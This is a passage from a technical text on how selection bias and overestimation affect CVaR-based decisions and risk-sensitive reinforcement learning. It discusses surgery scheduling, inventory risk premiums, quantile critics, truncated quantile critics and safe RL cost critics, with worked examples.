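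The expectation-based model uses the average of that second cost over 100 simulated scenarios, and the CVaR-based model uses its average over the worst 5% of them. Two robust models use only the mean and range of each operation's length instead of scenarios, and plan for the distribution that maximizes the expected cost or the CVaR. Tsang and colleagues then tested the schedules on 10,000 new scenarios from each of several distributions, some of which allowed much longer operations than the planning scenarios did.

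They define *out-of-sample disappointment* as

max{(V_out − V_opt)/V_opt, 0},

where V_opt is the cost that the model estimated for its own schedule and V_out is the cost on new scenarios. This is the understatement as a fraction of the estimate, with any overestimate of cost counted as zero. It carries no information about regret.

The largest test case had 80 operations, 32 rooms and 40 anesthesiologists. The expectation-based model had the largest disappointments, above 100% at the upper quantiles. The robust CVaR model's disappointments were the smallest at every quantile and varied the least. The robust expectation and ordinary CVaR models fell in between, with the robust expectation model doing better when the test distribution departed furthest from the planning scenarios. The ordinary CVaR model was too slow to solve for the whole hospital at this size, so its result comes from an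 approximation that splits the problem into parts.

This need not contradict the earlier finding that choosing by CVaR produces a larger overestimate than choosing by the mean, because the models estimate different things. A CVaR-based estimate is an average over bad scenarios, and the robust CVaR model's estimate is the worst CVaR that the known means and ranges permit. Later costs are less likely to exceed these estimates than an estimate of the mean, regardless of how good the schedule is. If each simulated day counts as a separate V_out, the expectation-based model's figures also reflect comparisons of bad days with an average day.

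Selection among noisy estimates explains little of the disappointment in the expectation-based model. Tsang and colleagues checked whether 100 scenarios were enough by computing statistical lower and upper bounds on the optimal cost. In the usual form of this check, the lower bound is the average estimated cost of optimized schedules, and the upper bound is the cost of such a schedule on fresh scenarios from the same distribution. The gap between the bounds directly measures the optimizer's curse, and it ranged from 0.06% to 1.05% across their six test cases. Disappointments of 100% must therefore come mostly from the changed distributions or from comparing single days with averages. They did not report the same check for the CVaR-based model, where the curse should be larger.

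The least disappointing schedule wasn't always the cheapest. When operation lengths stayed within their original range, the two scenario-based models had lower total costs than the robust ones because they opened fewer rooms. The robust schedules became cheaper at the upper quantiles only when Tsang and colleagues widened the range by 25% or 50%. At 50%, the expectation-based schedule led to about twice as much waiting as the robust CVaR schedule.

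### Risk over repeated rounds of learning

A retailer that sets stock levels for thousands of products doesn't make a single one-off decision. It applies one rule to thousands of samples. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, study the combined risk of such rules. They take the CVaR of the cost over the training sample and the future outcome together, and subtract the lowest CVaR that a decision maker who knew the distribution could achieve. They split the difference into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

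- *Post-sample regret* is the regret of the chosen action, averaged over all the samples that might have led to the choice.
- The *sample-risk premium* is the combined CVaR minus the average of the chosen actions' own CVaRs.

The premium would be zero if the retailer cared only about the mean, because averaging within each round and then across rounds gives the overall average. CVaR lacks this property. In the smallest example, α is 1/2 and the decision maker has two actions. The first always costs 1. The second costs 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so the worst half of its outcomes is split equally between 2 and 0 and also averages 1. Both actions are therefore optimal. The rule uses one past outcome of the second action, selecting the first action if that outcome was 2 and the second if it was 0.

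Over many rounds, this rule produces a cost of 2 in 3/16 of cases, 1 in 4/16 and 0 in 9/16. The worst half contains all the 2s, all the 1s and zeros from another 1/16 of cases, and averages 1.25. Post-sample regret is zero and the premium is 0.25. Taking the worst half of each action's outcomes separately would replace half of the 1s with zeros.

The threshold formula for CVaR gives the same result. The best threshold is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, but the pooled costs must share a single threshold. Sharing creates the premium, which is zero exactly when one threshold is best for almost every action the rule might choose. The same inequality underlies threshold bias, but here it applies to true distributions instead of samples.

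Besbes and Rieger distinguish the premium from the optimizer's curse. The premium is the gap between two true values, while the curse is the gap between an estimate and a true value, so the premium would remain even if the decision maker knew the exact risk of each chosen action. Either can occur without the other. In the two-action example, the rule doesn't estimate any risk, so there is no optimizer's curse, yet the premium is positive. With the ten identical actions, the agent overestimates the action it chooses, but the premium is zero because the pooled returns have the same distribution as each action's returns.

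In their numerical examples, the premium makes up about 74% to 97% of the combined regret for rules that minimize the plug-in CVaR. The lower end comes from a problem in which the decision maker picks a number and the loss is half the squared distance between that number and a random outcome. When α = 0.05 and outcomes follow an exponential distribution truncated at a high value, the premium's share rises from 74% with 100 observations to 85% with 1,600. With a more skewed lognormal outcome, it stays near 93%.

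The upper end comes from a stock-ordering problem. A retailer buys units at 0.5 each and sells them at 1, demand is uniform between 0 and 1, and α is 0.10. The best order is 0.05, and its profit averages 0.0125 over the worst tenth of outcomes. With 110 past demands, the plug-in rule orders the sixth smallest of them. According to Besbes and Rieger's figures, combined regret is then about 0.0098, more than three quarters of the best order's 0.0125, and the premium accounts for 0.0074 of it. With 6,430 past demands, combined regret falls to about 0.0014 and the premium's share rises to 97%. The share rises because post-sample regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the premium only in proportion to 1/√n, not because more data makes the rule riskier.

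These percentages come from two kinds of problem with known distributions. The theory behind them describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, and results from finite samples may be far from that. For the lognormal outcome, the ratio of the premium to the post-sample regret should approach 418, but with 1,600 observations it is 14.

The premium can also persist however much data the rule has. In a companion paper, *Beyond Expected Profit* (2026), Besbes and Rieger describe a demand distribution with two possible values under which the plug-in rule never stops switching between the lowest and highest sensible orders. Both orders are optimal, so post-sample regret is zero, but the premium settles at a positive constant. They also prove that aversion to tail risk slows the best possible rate at which worst-case regret shrinks, from 1/√n to n^(−1/4), so halving that regret takes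 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

Reducing combined risk may require worse individual choices. Rules that average several neighbouring past demands give steadier orders and achieve the n^(−1/4) rate. But when Besbes and Rieger computed rules that minimize worst-case combined regret for a given sample size, those rules often lowered the premium by raising post-sample regret. A retailer that spreads its risk over thousands of products might accept that trade-off. Someone who has already seen the data and will act on it only once bears only the risk of the chosen action, which doesn't include the premium.

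## How the error spreads through a learned critic

A reinforcement learning agent that bootstraps uses its own estimate for the chosen action as training data, so an overestimate in one state raises the estimates for the states that lead to it.

### One update

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. A quantile critic can learn from this transition in four steps:

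1. Compute the 5% CVaR of every action available in s′ from its lowest atoms.
2. Select the action with the highest result.
3. Multiply each atom of the selected action by γ and add r. This gives one target per atom.
4. Move the atoms for (s, a) towards these targets.

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, describe this as the common way to make a distributional critic risk-averse.

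Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9, and the critic has 25 atoms. For both actions available in s′, the two lowest atoms should be −20 and −10, so the true 5% CVaR is −18. The critic's lowest atom is 5 points too low for one action and 5 points too high for the other, which makes the CVaR estimates −22 and −14. The agent selects the action with the −14 estimate. The lowest target is then 1 + 0.9 × (−15) = −12.5, when it should be −17. The targets' 5% CVaR is −11.6 instead of −15.2, an error of 3.6 points, which is 0.9 times the 4-point error in the selected action's estimate.

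If a always leads to s′, repeated updates move the atoms for (s, a) to these targets. The reward is observed, but the critic supplies everything in the targets about later outcomes. When the two errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the selected estimate is 2 points too high on average, and 1.8 points of that error pass to the preceding state. An agent that chose by the mean would pass on 0.09 points.

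Lim and Malik follow the standard practice of computing the targets from a copy of the network that they update only periodically. This stabilizes training, but the same copy both selects the action and estimates its value, so the selection error stays in the target.

Random transitions can dilute the error. Suppose a leads to s′ only half the time and otherwise to a state without bad outcomes. The worst 5% of returns from (s, a) are then the worst 10% of returns from s′, and the lowest atom of s′ has 40% of the weight in the CVaR instead of 80%. If a leads to s′ only 4% of the time and s′ is much worse than the alternative, the whole distribution of s′ falls in the tail. The CVaR then depends heavily on the mean of s′, and an error in the lowest atom alone has little effect.

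### A ceiling on the accumulated error

The accumulation is easier to bound for an objective that applies CVaR afresh at each step. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, define it by

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α(V(s′)), where V(s′) = max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

Here the CVaR is taken over the random next state s′, and V(s′) is a single number that already includes the risk of later steps.

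Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the CVaR. If the critic overestimates V by e in every next state, the CVaR is therefore too high by exactly e. If it overestimates V by at most e on average, the CVaR is too high by at most e on average, because CVaR never falls when outcomes improve and random errors in the outcomes can only lower its average. Discounting reduces the inherited error to γe. Suppose that estimating and choosing in the current state add at most b. The overestimate there is then at most b + γe, and repeating the argument over many steps gives

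b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 the ceiling is 10b, and for γ = 0.99 it is 100b.

A simple chain of states shows how the error builds up. Each state offers two equally good actions, and both lead to the next state. As with the delivery robot, each estimate gets a fresh error of 2 points up or down, so choosing the higher estimate adds 1 point on average. With γ = 0.9, the value of the last state is 1 point too high. For the state before it, 0.9 of that error carries over and the choice adds 1, for an error of 1.9. One state earlier, 1.71 carries over and the error is 2.71. Ten decisions from the end, the error is 6.5, and it approaches the ceiling of 10 as the chain gets longer.

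In most problems, the error should be well below the ceiling, because reaching it requires the largest possible error at every step. If only every third state has a close choice and the others have one clearly better action, the error in an endless chain is 1/(1 − 0.9³), or about 3.7. More data also reduces b.

CVaR over next states can produce an error in the opposite direction, because it averages the next states with the lowest estimates, which tend to be those that the critic has underestimated. Suppose α is 0.5 and an action leads with equal chance to either of two equally good states, whose estimates are independently and with equal chance 2 points too high or too low. The CVaR is the lower of the two estimates, which averages 1 point too low. This underestimation can partly offset or outweigh the overestimation from taking the best action, depending on how many actions and how many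 next states have similar values.

Deng and colleagues bound the total estimation error, in either direction, for an agent that draws N samples from a simulator for every state and action. With rewards between 0 and 1, their general bound is proportional to 1/(α(1 − γ)²√N), apart from logarithmic terms. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because errors accumulate over steps, and the other because returns can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). They also prove that for a fixed α below γ, the hardest problems need about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as learning the mean does, or about 100 times as many when γ = 0.99.

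### A policy that climbs the critic's errors

An agent that can apply any torque within a range to a robot arm cannot compare its actions one by one, so it usually has a second network, the actor, which outputs an action for each state. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how risk-sensitive versions train the actor to maximize the CVaR computed from the critic. Training adjusts the action in the direction that raises this estimate fastest, whether the estimate rises because the true CVaR does or because of the critic's error.

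Let x be the distance from the best action, and suppose the true CVaR falls by kx²/2 as the actor moves away from it. Near this point, the critic's error adds a slope g, which may be positive or negative:

estimated CVaR = C* − kx²/2 + gx,

where C* is the true CVaR of the best action. The estimate peaks at x = g/k. At that point it is g²/2k above C*, and the true CVaR is g²/2k below C*. The critic therefore overestimates the actor's choice by g²/k, whichever sign g has. The understatement of risk is twice the regret, as it was for portfolios chosen from ample data.

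The actor's action can be overestimated even if the actor doesn't reach the peak of the critic's estimate. If the slope of the critic's error averages zero, a small gradient step from any starting point raises the error at the actor's action on average. Each extra action dimension adds another direction in which the step can raise the error. The critic's next target uses the actor's action in s′, so the error passes back to the estimate for the preceding state and action, as it does when the agent chooses from a list of actions.

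Noise in the tail matters more with continuous actions than it does among equally good discrete ones, because the overestimate grows with the square of the error. For normal returns, the standard error of the 5% CVaR is about 2.5 times that of the mean. If the error slopes differ by the same factor and the curvature k is equal, the overestimate is about six times as large for the CVaR as for the mean. This calculation assumes small, smooth errors, but a neural critic may have large errors for actions missing from its data, and these can push the actor's choice to the edge of the permitted range.

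### Lowering the risk level

CVaR is never above the mean, so using it in the target lowers the value estimates. *RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents this as a remedy for overestimation. The method trains teams of agents to cooperate in battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent learns a return distribution for each of its own actions and chooses among them by CVaR. A mixing network combines the agents' CVaR values into a team value C, and the training target is r + γ max C. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that C is not the CVaR of the team's return.

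They define the bias after an update as γ(max C − max Q), where Q is the corresponding team value based on means. They prove that lowering α never increases the average of this bias, and that some α makes it negative. The first result holds because lowering α never raises any CVaR, and neither taking the maximum nor mixing reverses the order. To show that the bias can be negative, they write each CVaR as the mean times a factor between 0 and 1. This works only for positive returns, since a mean of −5 and a CVaR of −10 give a factor of 2.

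The larger problem for a risk-averse agent is that the proof compares the CVaR with Q, the mean of the same learned distribution. The bias can therefore be negative even if the critic has learned that distribution perfectly. For the ten identical actions with 400 trials each, choosing by the mean gives an estimate 0.08 above the true mean of zero, and choosing by the 5% CVaR gives an estimate of about −1.86. By the RMIX definition, leaving out the discount, the bias falls from 0.08 to −1.86, but the estimate is still 0.20 above the true CVaR of −2.06.

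Lowering the risk level can offset overestimation of the mean return, and truncated quantile critics discard their highest atoms for a similar purpose. But lowering the risk level doesn't correct an overestimate of CVaR, because the true CVaR falls too. When returns are normally distributed, the selection bias even increases as the risk level falls.

RMIX won more battles than the comparison methods in most of the six test scenarios. Versions with fixed risk levels from 0.1 to 1 also learned well in the two scenarios where Qiu and colleagues tried them. Win rates are evidence that the agents cooperated better, but they do not measure the error in the CVaR estimates.

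### When experience corrects the error

An online agent, which collects new data by acting, retries the actions it overrates and may quickly correct errors caused by ordinary noise. But a catastrophe with a 1% chance per trial takes 100 further trials on average to appear, and the agent needs 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Deng and colleagues found the same dependence when α is below the probability of every possible transition, so only the worst next state matters. If the rarest transition has probability p, the agent needs about 1/p samples for each state and action, ignoring logarithmic terms. Their algorithm uses the lowest value among the observed next states. Missing a state can only raise that minimum, so the resulting errors are all optimistic and can't cancel each other.

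Even after the catastrophe appears, a quantile critic may be slow to respond. In the rare-catastrophe example, where an action returns either 10 or −100, the lowest of 25 atoms never settles at −100. With 100 atoms, the number Lim and Malik used, the lowest one estimates the 0.5% quantile and should reach −100. Suppose a target below an atom moves it down by 0.995 points and a target above moves it up by 0.005. In 100 typical updates, one catastrophe lowers the atom by 0.995 and the 99 other returns raise it by 0.495, a net fall of 0.5. Falling from 10 to −100 therefore takes about 22,000 updates. A larger step size reduces that number, and replaying old transitions lets the agent make many updates per trial. But each step is the same size whether the catastrophe is a loss of 100 points or 1,000. The correction must then pass back through the earlier states, one state per update when targets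 look only one step ahead.

An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions and never tries an action again. If its records of a dangerous action contain no catastrophe, further training only fits the critic more closely to those records. The agent may also overrate an action missing from the records, since the critic still outputs a value for it. The records contain no outcome that could correct that value, and it can enter the training targets of every state that leads to the one where the action is available.

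Even an online agent may never retry an action it underrates, such as one whose rare catastrophe happened on an early trial. With random exploration, the agent occasionally retries such actions. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) instead makes the estimates optimistic for actions the agent has rarely tried.

After n trials of an action in a state, the method takes a share c/√n of the probability from the bottom of the return distribution and moves it to the highest possible return. The constant c sets the strength of the optimism, which fades as n grows. With c = 1 and n = 100, the share is 10%, so the optimistic 25% CVaR is the average of the outcomes between the 10th and 35th percentiles. The method uses this distribution both to choose actions and to form the targets. This deliberately spreads the optimism back to earlier states and encourages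 the agent to head for poorly explored parts of the problem.

Keramati and colleagues tested the method on a machine-replacement problem and on simulated treatment of HIV and diabetes. It learned policies with a good 25% CVaR faster than versions that explored at random. For three simulated diabetes patients, it also reduced the share of episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar during learning, from 11.2% to 4.2%, from 2.3% to 1.4%, and from 3.3% to 1.7%. The researchers attribute this to the method reaching a safe policy sooner.

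"Being Optimistic to Be Conservative: Quickly Learning a CVaR Policy" moves a share c/√n of the probability from an action's worst returns to the best possible return, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. This optimism helps with actions that the agent underrates, but it adds to the error for those it already overrates. The paper recommends the method for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic. With c = 1, the shift removes a 1% catastrophe from the distribution until the agent has tried the action 10,000 times. The paper also proves that, with a large enough c, the estimate for a fixed policy is very likely to be at or above its true CVaR, which is useful for exploration but makes the estimate unsuitable for comparison with a safety limit. The method also doesn't suit an offline agent, which can't run the new trials that justify the optimism.

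### A different problem that more data cannot solve

An agent can also choose badly when every estimate is correct. Lim and Malik use small decision problems to prove that the four-step update may find neither the policy with the best per-step CVaR nor the one with the best CVaR over the whole episode.

A gamble pays 1 with 80% probability. If it fails, the agent gets one more attempt with the same odds, and a second failure pays nothing. Rewards are not discounted. The chance of two failures is 4%, so the 10% CVaR of the whole gamble is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 1)/0.10 = 0.6.

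Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 0.01 instead of starting the gamble. A critic that has learned the full distribution gives the gamble a CVaR of 0.6, so the agent gambles. Under the per-step objective, the state after one failure is worth 0, because the worst 10% of outcomes from there are all 0. The agent reaches that state 20% of the time, so the whole gamble is also worth 0, and the best per-step policy takes the 0.01.

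Now suppose the agent must start the gamble, but after a failure it can take 0.01 instead of trying again. The second attempt has a 10% CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the 0.01. Its return is then 0.01 in 20% of episodes, so its CVaR over the whole episode is 0.01. Always making the second attempt would have given a CVaR of 0.6.

If the critic overrated the second attempt by just 0.02, the agent would switch to it, and the CVaR at the start would rise from 0.01 to about 0.6. The upper bound of b/(1 − γ) therefore holds for the per-step objective but not for the four-step update, where a small error can replace one whole return distribution with another.

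The loss can be much larger. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the agent chooses twice between losing 5 for certain and a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. At α = 0.10, a greedy agent accepts the certain loss both times, for a total of −10. Gambling both times has a CVaR of 79 by their definition, although their table prints 7.9.

More data doesn't help in any of these cases, because the agent already knows every distribution exactly. The best decision for the whole episode depends on what has happened so far, which the state doesn't record. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running total of past rewards to the state, so that policies that depend only on the expanded state can be optimal for CVaR. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) instead considers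 changing the objective to a form of CVaR that is consistent over time, so that an agent has no reason to abandon its original plan later.

Lim and Malik keep the whole-episode objective and carry a threshold forward. The threshold starts at the α-quantile of the chosen action's return, and each reward r changes it from t to (t − r)/γ. The agent then takes the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold. In the gamble, the threshold is 1. After a failure, the expected shortfall is 0.2 for a second attempt and 0.99 for the certain 0.01, so the agent tries again. Their theory covers problems where the best policy depends only on the current state, and they leave open whether the algorithm always converges. The optimizer's curse remains because the agent still picks the best of several noisy estimates.

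The two rules were also compared in a stock-option problem, with training on unlimited simulated prices and testing on new prices from the same simulator. The threshold rule achieved a better CVaR, most clearly at low α. A shortage of data can't explain this gap, but errors in the neural networks might contribute to it. In the Atari game Asterix, an agent using the four-step rule had a worse 25% CVaR after 30 million training steps than one trained on the mean, but this comparison used only three training runs.

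A mismatch of objectives causes regret even when selection bias is zero. Comparing a per-step critic with the returns of whole episodes can make this mismatch look like selection bias. Suppose an episode leads with equal chance to a certain return of 0.5 or to a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise. The gamble's 10% CVaR is also 0.5, so the per-step value at the start is 0.5. Over whole episodes, the 10% CVaR is only 0.375. The critic would appear to overestimate by 0.125, even though its estimate is exactly right for the per-step objective and the agent has made no choice.

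## Truncated quantile critics

Truncated quantile critics (TQC), which Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced in 2020, limit the overestimation that bootstrapping spreads from state to state. The method discards the highest predicted returns and trains the critics on the rest.

Kuznetsov and colleagues designed TQC for agents that maximize the mean return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends TQC where overestimation leads an agent towards unsafe actions, and adds that a distributional critic can also help an agent avoid rare but severe failures. An agent that used the same critics for both purposes would need truncation to correct its estimates of the tail as well as the mean.

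### The algorithm

TQC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. SAC trains two critics and puts the lower of their predictions into each target. TQC replaces them with N quantile critics of M atoms each and drops d atoms per critic. The usual setting is N = 5, M = 25 and d = 2. After a transition from state s and action a to state s′ with reward r, the algorithm does the following:

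1. The actor proposes an action a′ for s′, and a slowly updated copy of each critic predicts 25 atoms for that action.
2. The algorithm pools the 125 atoms, sorts them from lowest to highest, and drops the top dN = 10.
3. It turns each of the 115 remaining atoms z into a target, r + γ(z + b), where b is the bonus for unpredictability.
4. It moves every atom of all five critics for (s, a) towards these 115 targets.
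5. It adjusts the actor to raise the average of all 125 atoms, plus the bonus.

The last step uses untruncated predictions because the critics have already learned from truncated targets. Truncating again would apply the correction twice.

Because the critics' atoms are pooled before truncation, a critic with unusually high predictions loses more atoms than the others. If the five critics always lost equal numbers, each would account for 20% of the dropped atoms. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the critic losing the most accounted for about 35%, and the one losing the least for 9%. But which critic lost the most varied by state and action, and the losses were almost equal over all the data, so no critic was too high everywhere.

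TQC also offers finer control than taking the minimum of several critics, because a designer can adjust it by one atom at a time instead of one critic at a time. The average of the lowest 92% of outcomes is the CVaR at a risk level of 0.92, so the truncated target is slightly risk-averse. Truncation lowers the target more when returns vary more. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider this useful because variable returns tend to increase overestimation, but truncation also lowers the value of an action with variable returns when the critics have estimated it correctly.

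### The 2020 results

The first experiment used a problem with a single state, where the true values are known. The agent chose a number between −1 and 1 and received a reward given by a curve with three peaks, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The critics learned from one noisy reward for each of 50 evenly spaced actions. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared TQC with two alternatives, the average of 3 to 50 critics and the minimum of 2 to 10, and repeated each setting 100 times. With a suitable d, TQC had the smallest bias and the lowest variance of error. Both results concern errors in the mean return, averaged over all actions rather than measured at the chosen one.

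The main comparison used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, in thousands. TD3 is another algorithm that uses the lower of two critics' predictions. The researchers chose a value of d for each task, using separate evaluation runs.

| Task | Best d | TD3 | SAC | TQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 3.31 | 2.86 | 3.71 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 15.12 | 12.41 | 18.09 |
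| Walker2d | 2 | 5.11 | 5.76 | 7.03 |
| Ant | 2 | 5.68 | 6.16 | 8.01 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 5.40 | 7.76 | 9.54 |

TQC had the highest average on every task, and its lead was statistically significant on all but Hopper. Truncation can't explain the whole lead. On HalfCheetah the best setting drops no atoms, yet TQC scored 46% higher than SAC and 20% higher than TD3. That gain must come from other changes, such as the quantile representation, the five critics or the larger networks.

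Kuznetsov and colleagues tested these changes one at a time on Humanoid and Walker2d, with four training runs per setting. Larger networks alone did not reliably help SAC. Predicting quantiles helped on both tasks, most clearly on Humanoid. Adding critics also helped on both, but the benefit levelled off at about three. Pooling before truncating worked best on Humanoid, while truncating each critic first seemed better on Walker2d. Among values of d from 0 to 5, performance peaked at 2 or 3 and was clearly worse without truncation. Using more than 15 atoms made little difference. Training took about three and a half times as long as with SAC.

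They also tried to match TQC by changing how many critics SAC takes the minimum over. No number of critics improved on the published results, with either small or large networks.

### Later tests and automatic tuning

*Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) reran TQC with d fixed at 0, 2 or 5 on six MuJoCo tasks, and no single value worked well on all of them. With d = 0, TQC did much worse on three tasks and was unstable on Ant. With d = 2, it did best overall but was clearly behind on two tasks. With d = 5, it was competitive on only two.

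TQC no longer holds the record it set in 2020. *For SALE* (2023) compared TQC's original code with a newer algorithm, TD7, which did significantly better both early in training and after 5 million steps, even though TQC had settings tuned for each task. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) still uses truncation, with 5 critics, 25 atoms and d = 2. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) adapts truncation to critics that produce random samples of the return instead of fixed quantiles, and discards the highest samples.

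Each value of d needs its own training run, so searching for the best one uses up the experience that an efficient algorithm is supposed to save. Adaptively Calibrated Critics (ACC), a method by Dorka and colleagues, instead adjusts d during a single run. It compares the critics' mean predictions with the discounted returns that the agent then receives, and drops more atoms if the predictions are too high or fewer if they are too low. ACC updates d after at least 1,000 steps, using roughly the last 5,000 states and actions, and keeps it between 0 and 5. The value can be a fraction because ACC rounds the total number of atoms dropped from the pool. With five critics, for example, d = 2.4 means dropping 12 atoms.

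ACC matched the best fixed d on each task. It also had a lower average value error over the six tasks than any of the three fixed settings. The d it chose differed widely between tasks and often drifted during training, so even the best fixed d may be wrong for part of a run.

Some of TQC's inventors developed nearly the same idea at the same time and called it AdaTQC (Kuznetsov, Grishin and colleagues, 2021, *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning*). It estimates the bias from 200 recent episodes, comparing each prediction with up to 500 steps of observed rewards plus a predicted value for the rest. Every 50,000 steps, it raises or lowers the number of dropped atoms by one. The average bias stayed close to zero during training. A designer using fixed settings would have needed to try two to four values on most tasks, and more than six on Ant in MuJoCo, to match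 a single run of AdaTQC.

They also searched for the best fixed d in another simulator, PyBullet, and found 3 for Humanoid, 5 for Walker2d, 5 for Hopper, 2 for HalfCheetah and 3 for Ant. Four of the five are higher than the 2020 values. The simulator only partly explains the difference, because these runs also used two critics instead of five, and larger ensembles need less truncation.

### What truncation does to the tail

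Dropping the highest atoms leaves the lowest 92% of the original distribution, so the worst 5% of what remains is the worst 4.6% of the original (0.05 × 0.92 = 0.046). The 5% CVaR of the truncated distribution therefore equals the 4.6% CVaR of the original, whatever the original's shape.

Truncation usually lowers the mean more than the CVaR. The mean falls by 8% of the gap between the average of the dropped outcomes and the average of the rest. The 5% CVaR falls by 8% of the gap between the average of outcomes between the 4.6th and 5th percentiles and the average of all lower outcomes. For a standard normal distribution, these gaps are 2.02 and 0.43, so the mean falls by 0.16 and the CVaR by 0.03. These figures and those that follow are original calculations, not published results.

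| Atoms dropped per critic (of 25) | Share kept | Fall in mean | Fall in 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.64 | 0.21 |

In the example of ten identical actions, choosing by the mean leads to an overestimate of 0.08, and choosing by the 5% CVaR leads to an overestimate of 0.20. A single truncation with d = 2 would turn the first into an underestimate of 0.08 but would only reduce the second to 0.17. Cancelling the CVaR error would require dropping about ten atoms per critic, which would lower the estimated mean by eight times its original overestimate.

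Even the small correction of 0.03 can disappear when a critic has only 25 atoms. Suppose an action always leads to the same next state and next action. The lowest atom estimates the 2% quantile, which is the third-lowest target both among 125 targets and among 115. Truncation therefore leaves it where it was. The second atom estimates the 6% quantile and moves from the eighth-lowest target to the seventh-lowest. If the five critics agree, these two targets are equal, and the 5% CVaR doesn't change at all. (This ignores a slight smoothing that TQC applies to small errors.)

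Truncation removes the highest atoms, but the 5% CVaR depends only on the two lowest. In the earlier one-update example, dropping the top two of the critic's 25 atoms would change neither the agent's choice nor the 3.6-point error in the target's CVaR.

Truncation can affect the CVaR more than the mean when the distribution has a long lower tail. For the earlier action with a 1% chance of a −100 catastrophe, keeping the lowest 92% lowers the mean from 8.9 to 8.8 and the 5% CVaR from −12 to −13.9. But this happens only if the critic has learned about the catastrophe. If every recorded return is 10, all the atoms are 10, and dropping some of them leaves the estimate at 10, so truncation doesn't correct the estimates for the actions that the agent most overrates.

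### Truncating at every step

Bootstrapping repeats the truncation. The critics learn a truncated distribution for one state, and the algorithm truncates their predictions again to form the target for the state before it.

The effect of truncation depends on where the randomness enters. Suppose it all comes at the end of a chain of states and the critics agree. With 25 atoms and d = 2, the six lowest atoms pass back along the chain unchanged, apart from rewards and discounting, while the higher atoms fall slightly at each step. After 16 steps, the top 19 all equal the sixth. If the final distribution is normal, the mean has fallen by 0.89 standard deviations, but the 5% CVaR hasn't changed.

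Truncation lowers the estimated tail if every step adds new randomness. Suppose each reward has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, γ is 0.99, and the critic has enough atoms to represent the whole distribution. The true return has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and its 5% CVaR is 14.6 points below its mean. Dropping the top 8% at every step eventually makes the estimated mean about 34 points too low and the estimated CVaR about 26 points too low. The estimated CVaR falls because every outcome in an earlier state includes the return from later states, and truncation has already lowered the average of that return. Repeated truncation also reduces the estimated standard deviation to about 2.6 points.

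This narrowing is dangerous for an agent that tunes d to make the mean correct. Suppose overestimation raises all the atoms by 34 points, exactly offsetting the effect of truncation on the mean. The critic's 5% CVaR is then only 6 or 7 points below the correct mean instead of 14.6, so the critic overestimates the CVaR by about 8 points. A designer who checked only the average bias, as ACC and AdaTQC do, would conclude that the critic was accurate.

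Truncation can therefore correct an overestimated mean, but no setting reliably corrects both the mean and the tail. It can also make tail estimates too pessimistic, as it does in the same example without the overestimation. The size of the correction depends on the spread of the learned returns, the discount factor and the number of steps, but the error in a tail estimate depends on how much data the agent has about its worst outcomes.

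### Dropping the lowest costs

Safety methods that use cost critics need the opposite truncation, because an agent that seeks low costs tends to underestimate them. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) combines such a truncation with a new exploration rule. Its algorithm, COX-Q, tries to maximize reward while keeping the expected accumulated cost below a limit. It has five reward critics and five cost critics. It drops the highest pooled atoms for rewards, as TQC does, and the lowest for costs.

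COX-Q explores by shifting its actions toward ones that look promising on an optimistic estimate. When the predicted cost is above the limit, it removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the reward. It also shortens the shift if the full change would take the predicted mean cost over the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this protection depends on how accurate the cost critics are.

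They tested the algorithm on three groups of tasks, with different truncation in each:

- *Safe Velocity*, in which four simulated robots must move without exceeding a speed limit: 2 reward atoms and 5 cost atoms dropped.
- *Safe Navigation*, in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push an object while avoiding hazards: none dropped.
- *SMARTS*, a driving simulator with traffic: 1 reward atom and no cost atoms dropped.

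If the count is per critic, as in the original method, dropping the lowest 5 of 25 cost atoms keeps the highest 80%. The CVaR of a cost averages the highest values, so the truncated distribution's 5% CVaR is the original's 4% CVaR. For a standard normal cost, truncation raises the mean by 0.35 and the 5% CVaR by 0.09. Dropping the highest five atoms of a standard normal return lowers its mean and 5% CVaR by the same amounts. COX-Q uses a much wider tail, about the worst half of the cost atoms, and at that level truncation raises the CVaR of a standard normal cost by 0.17.

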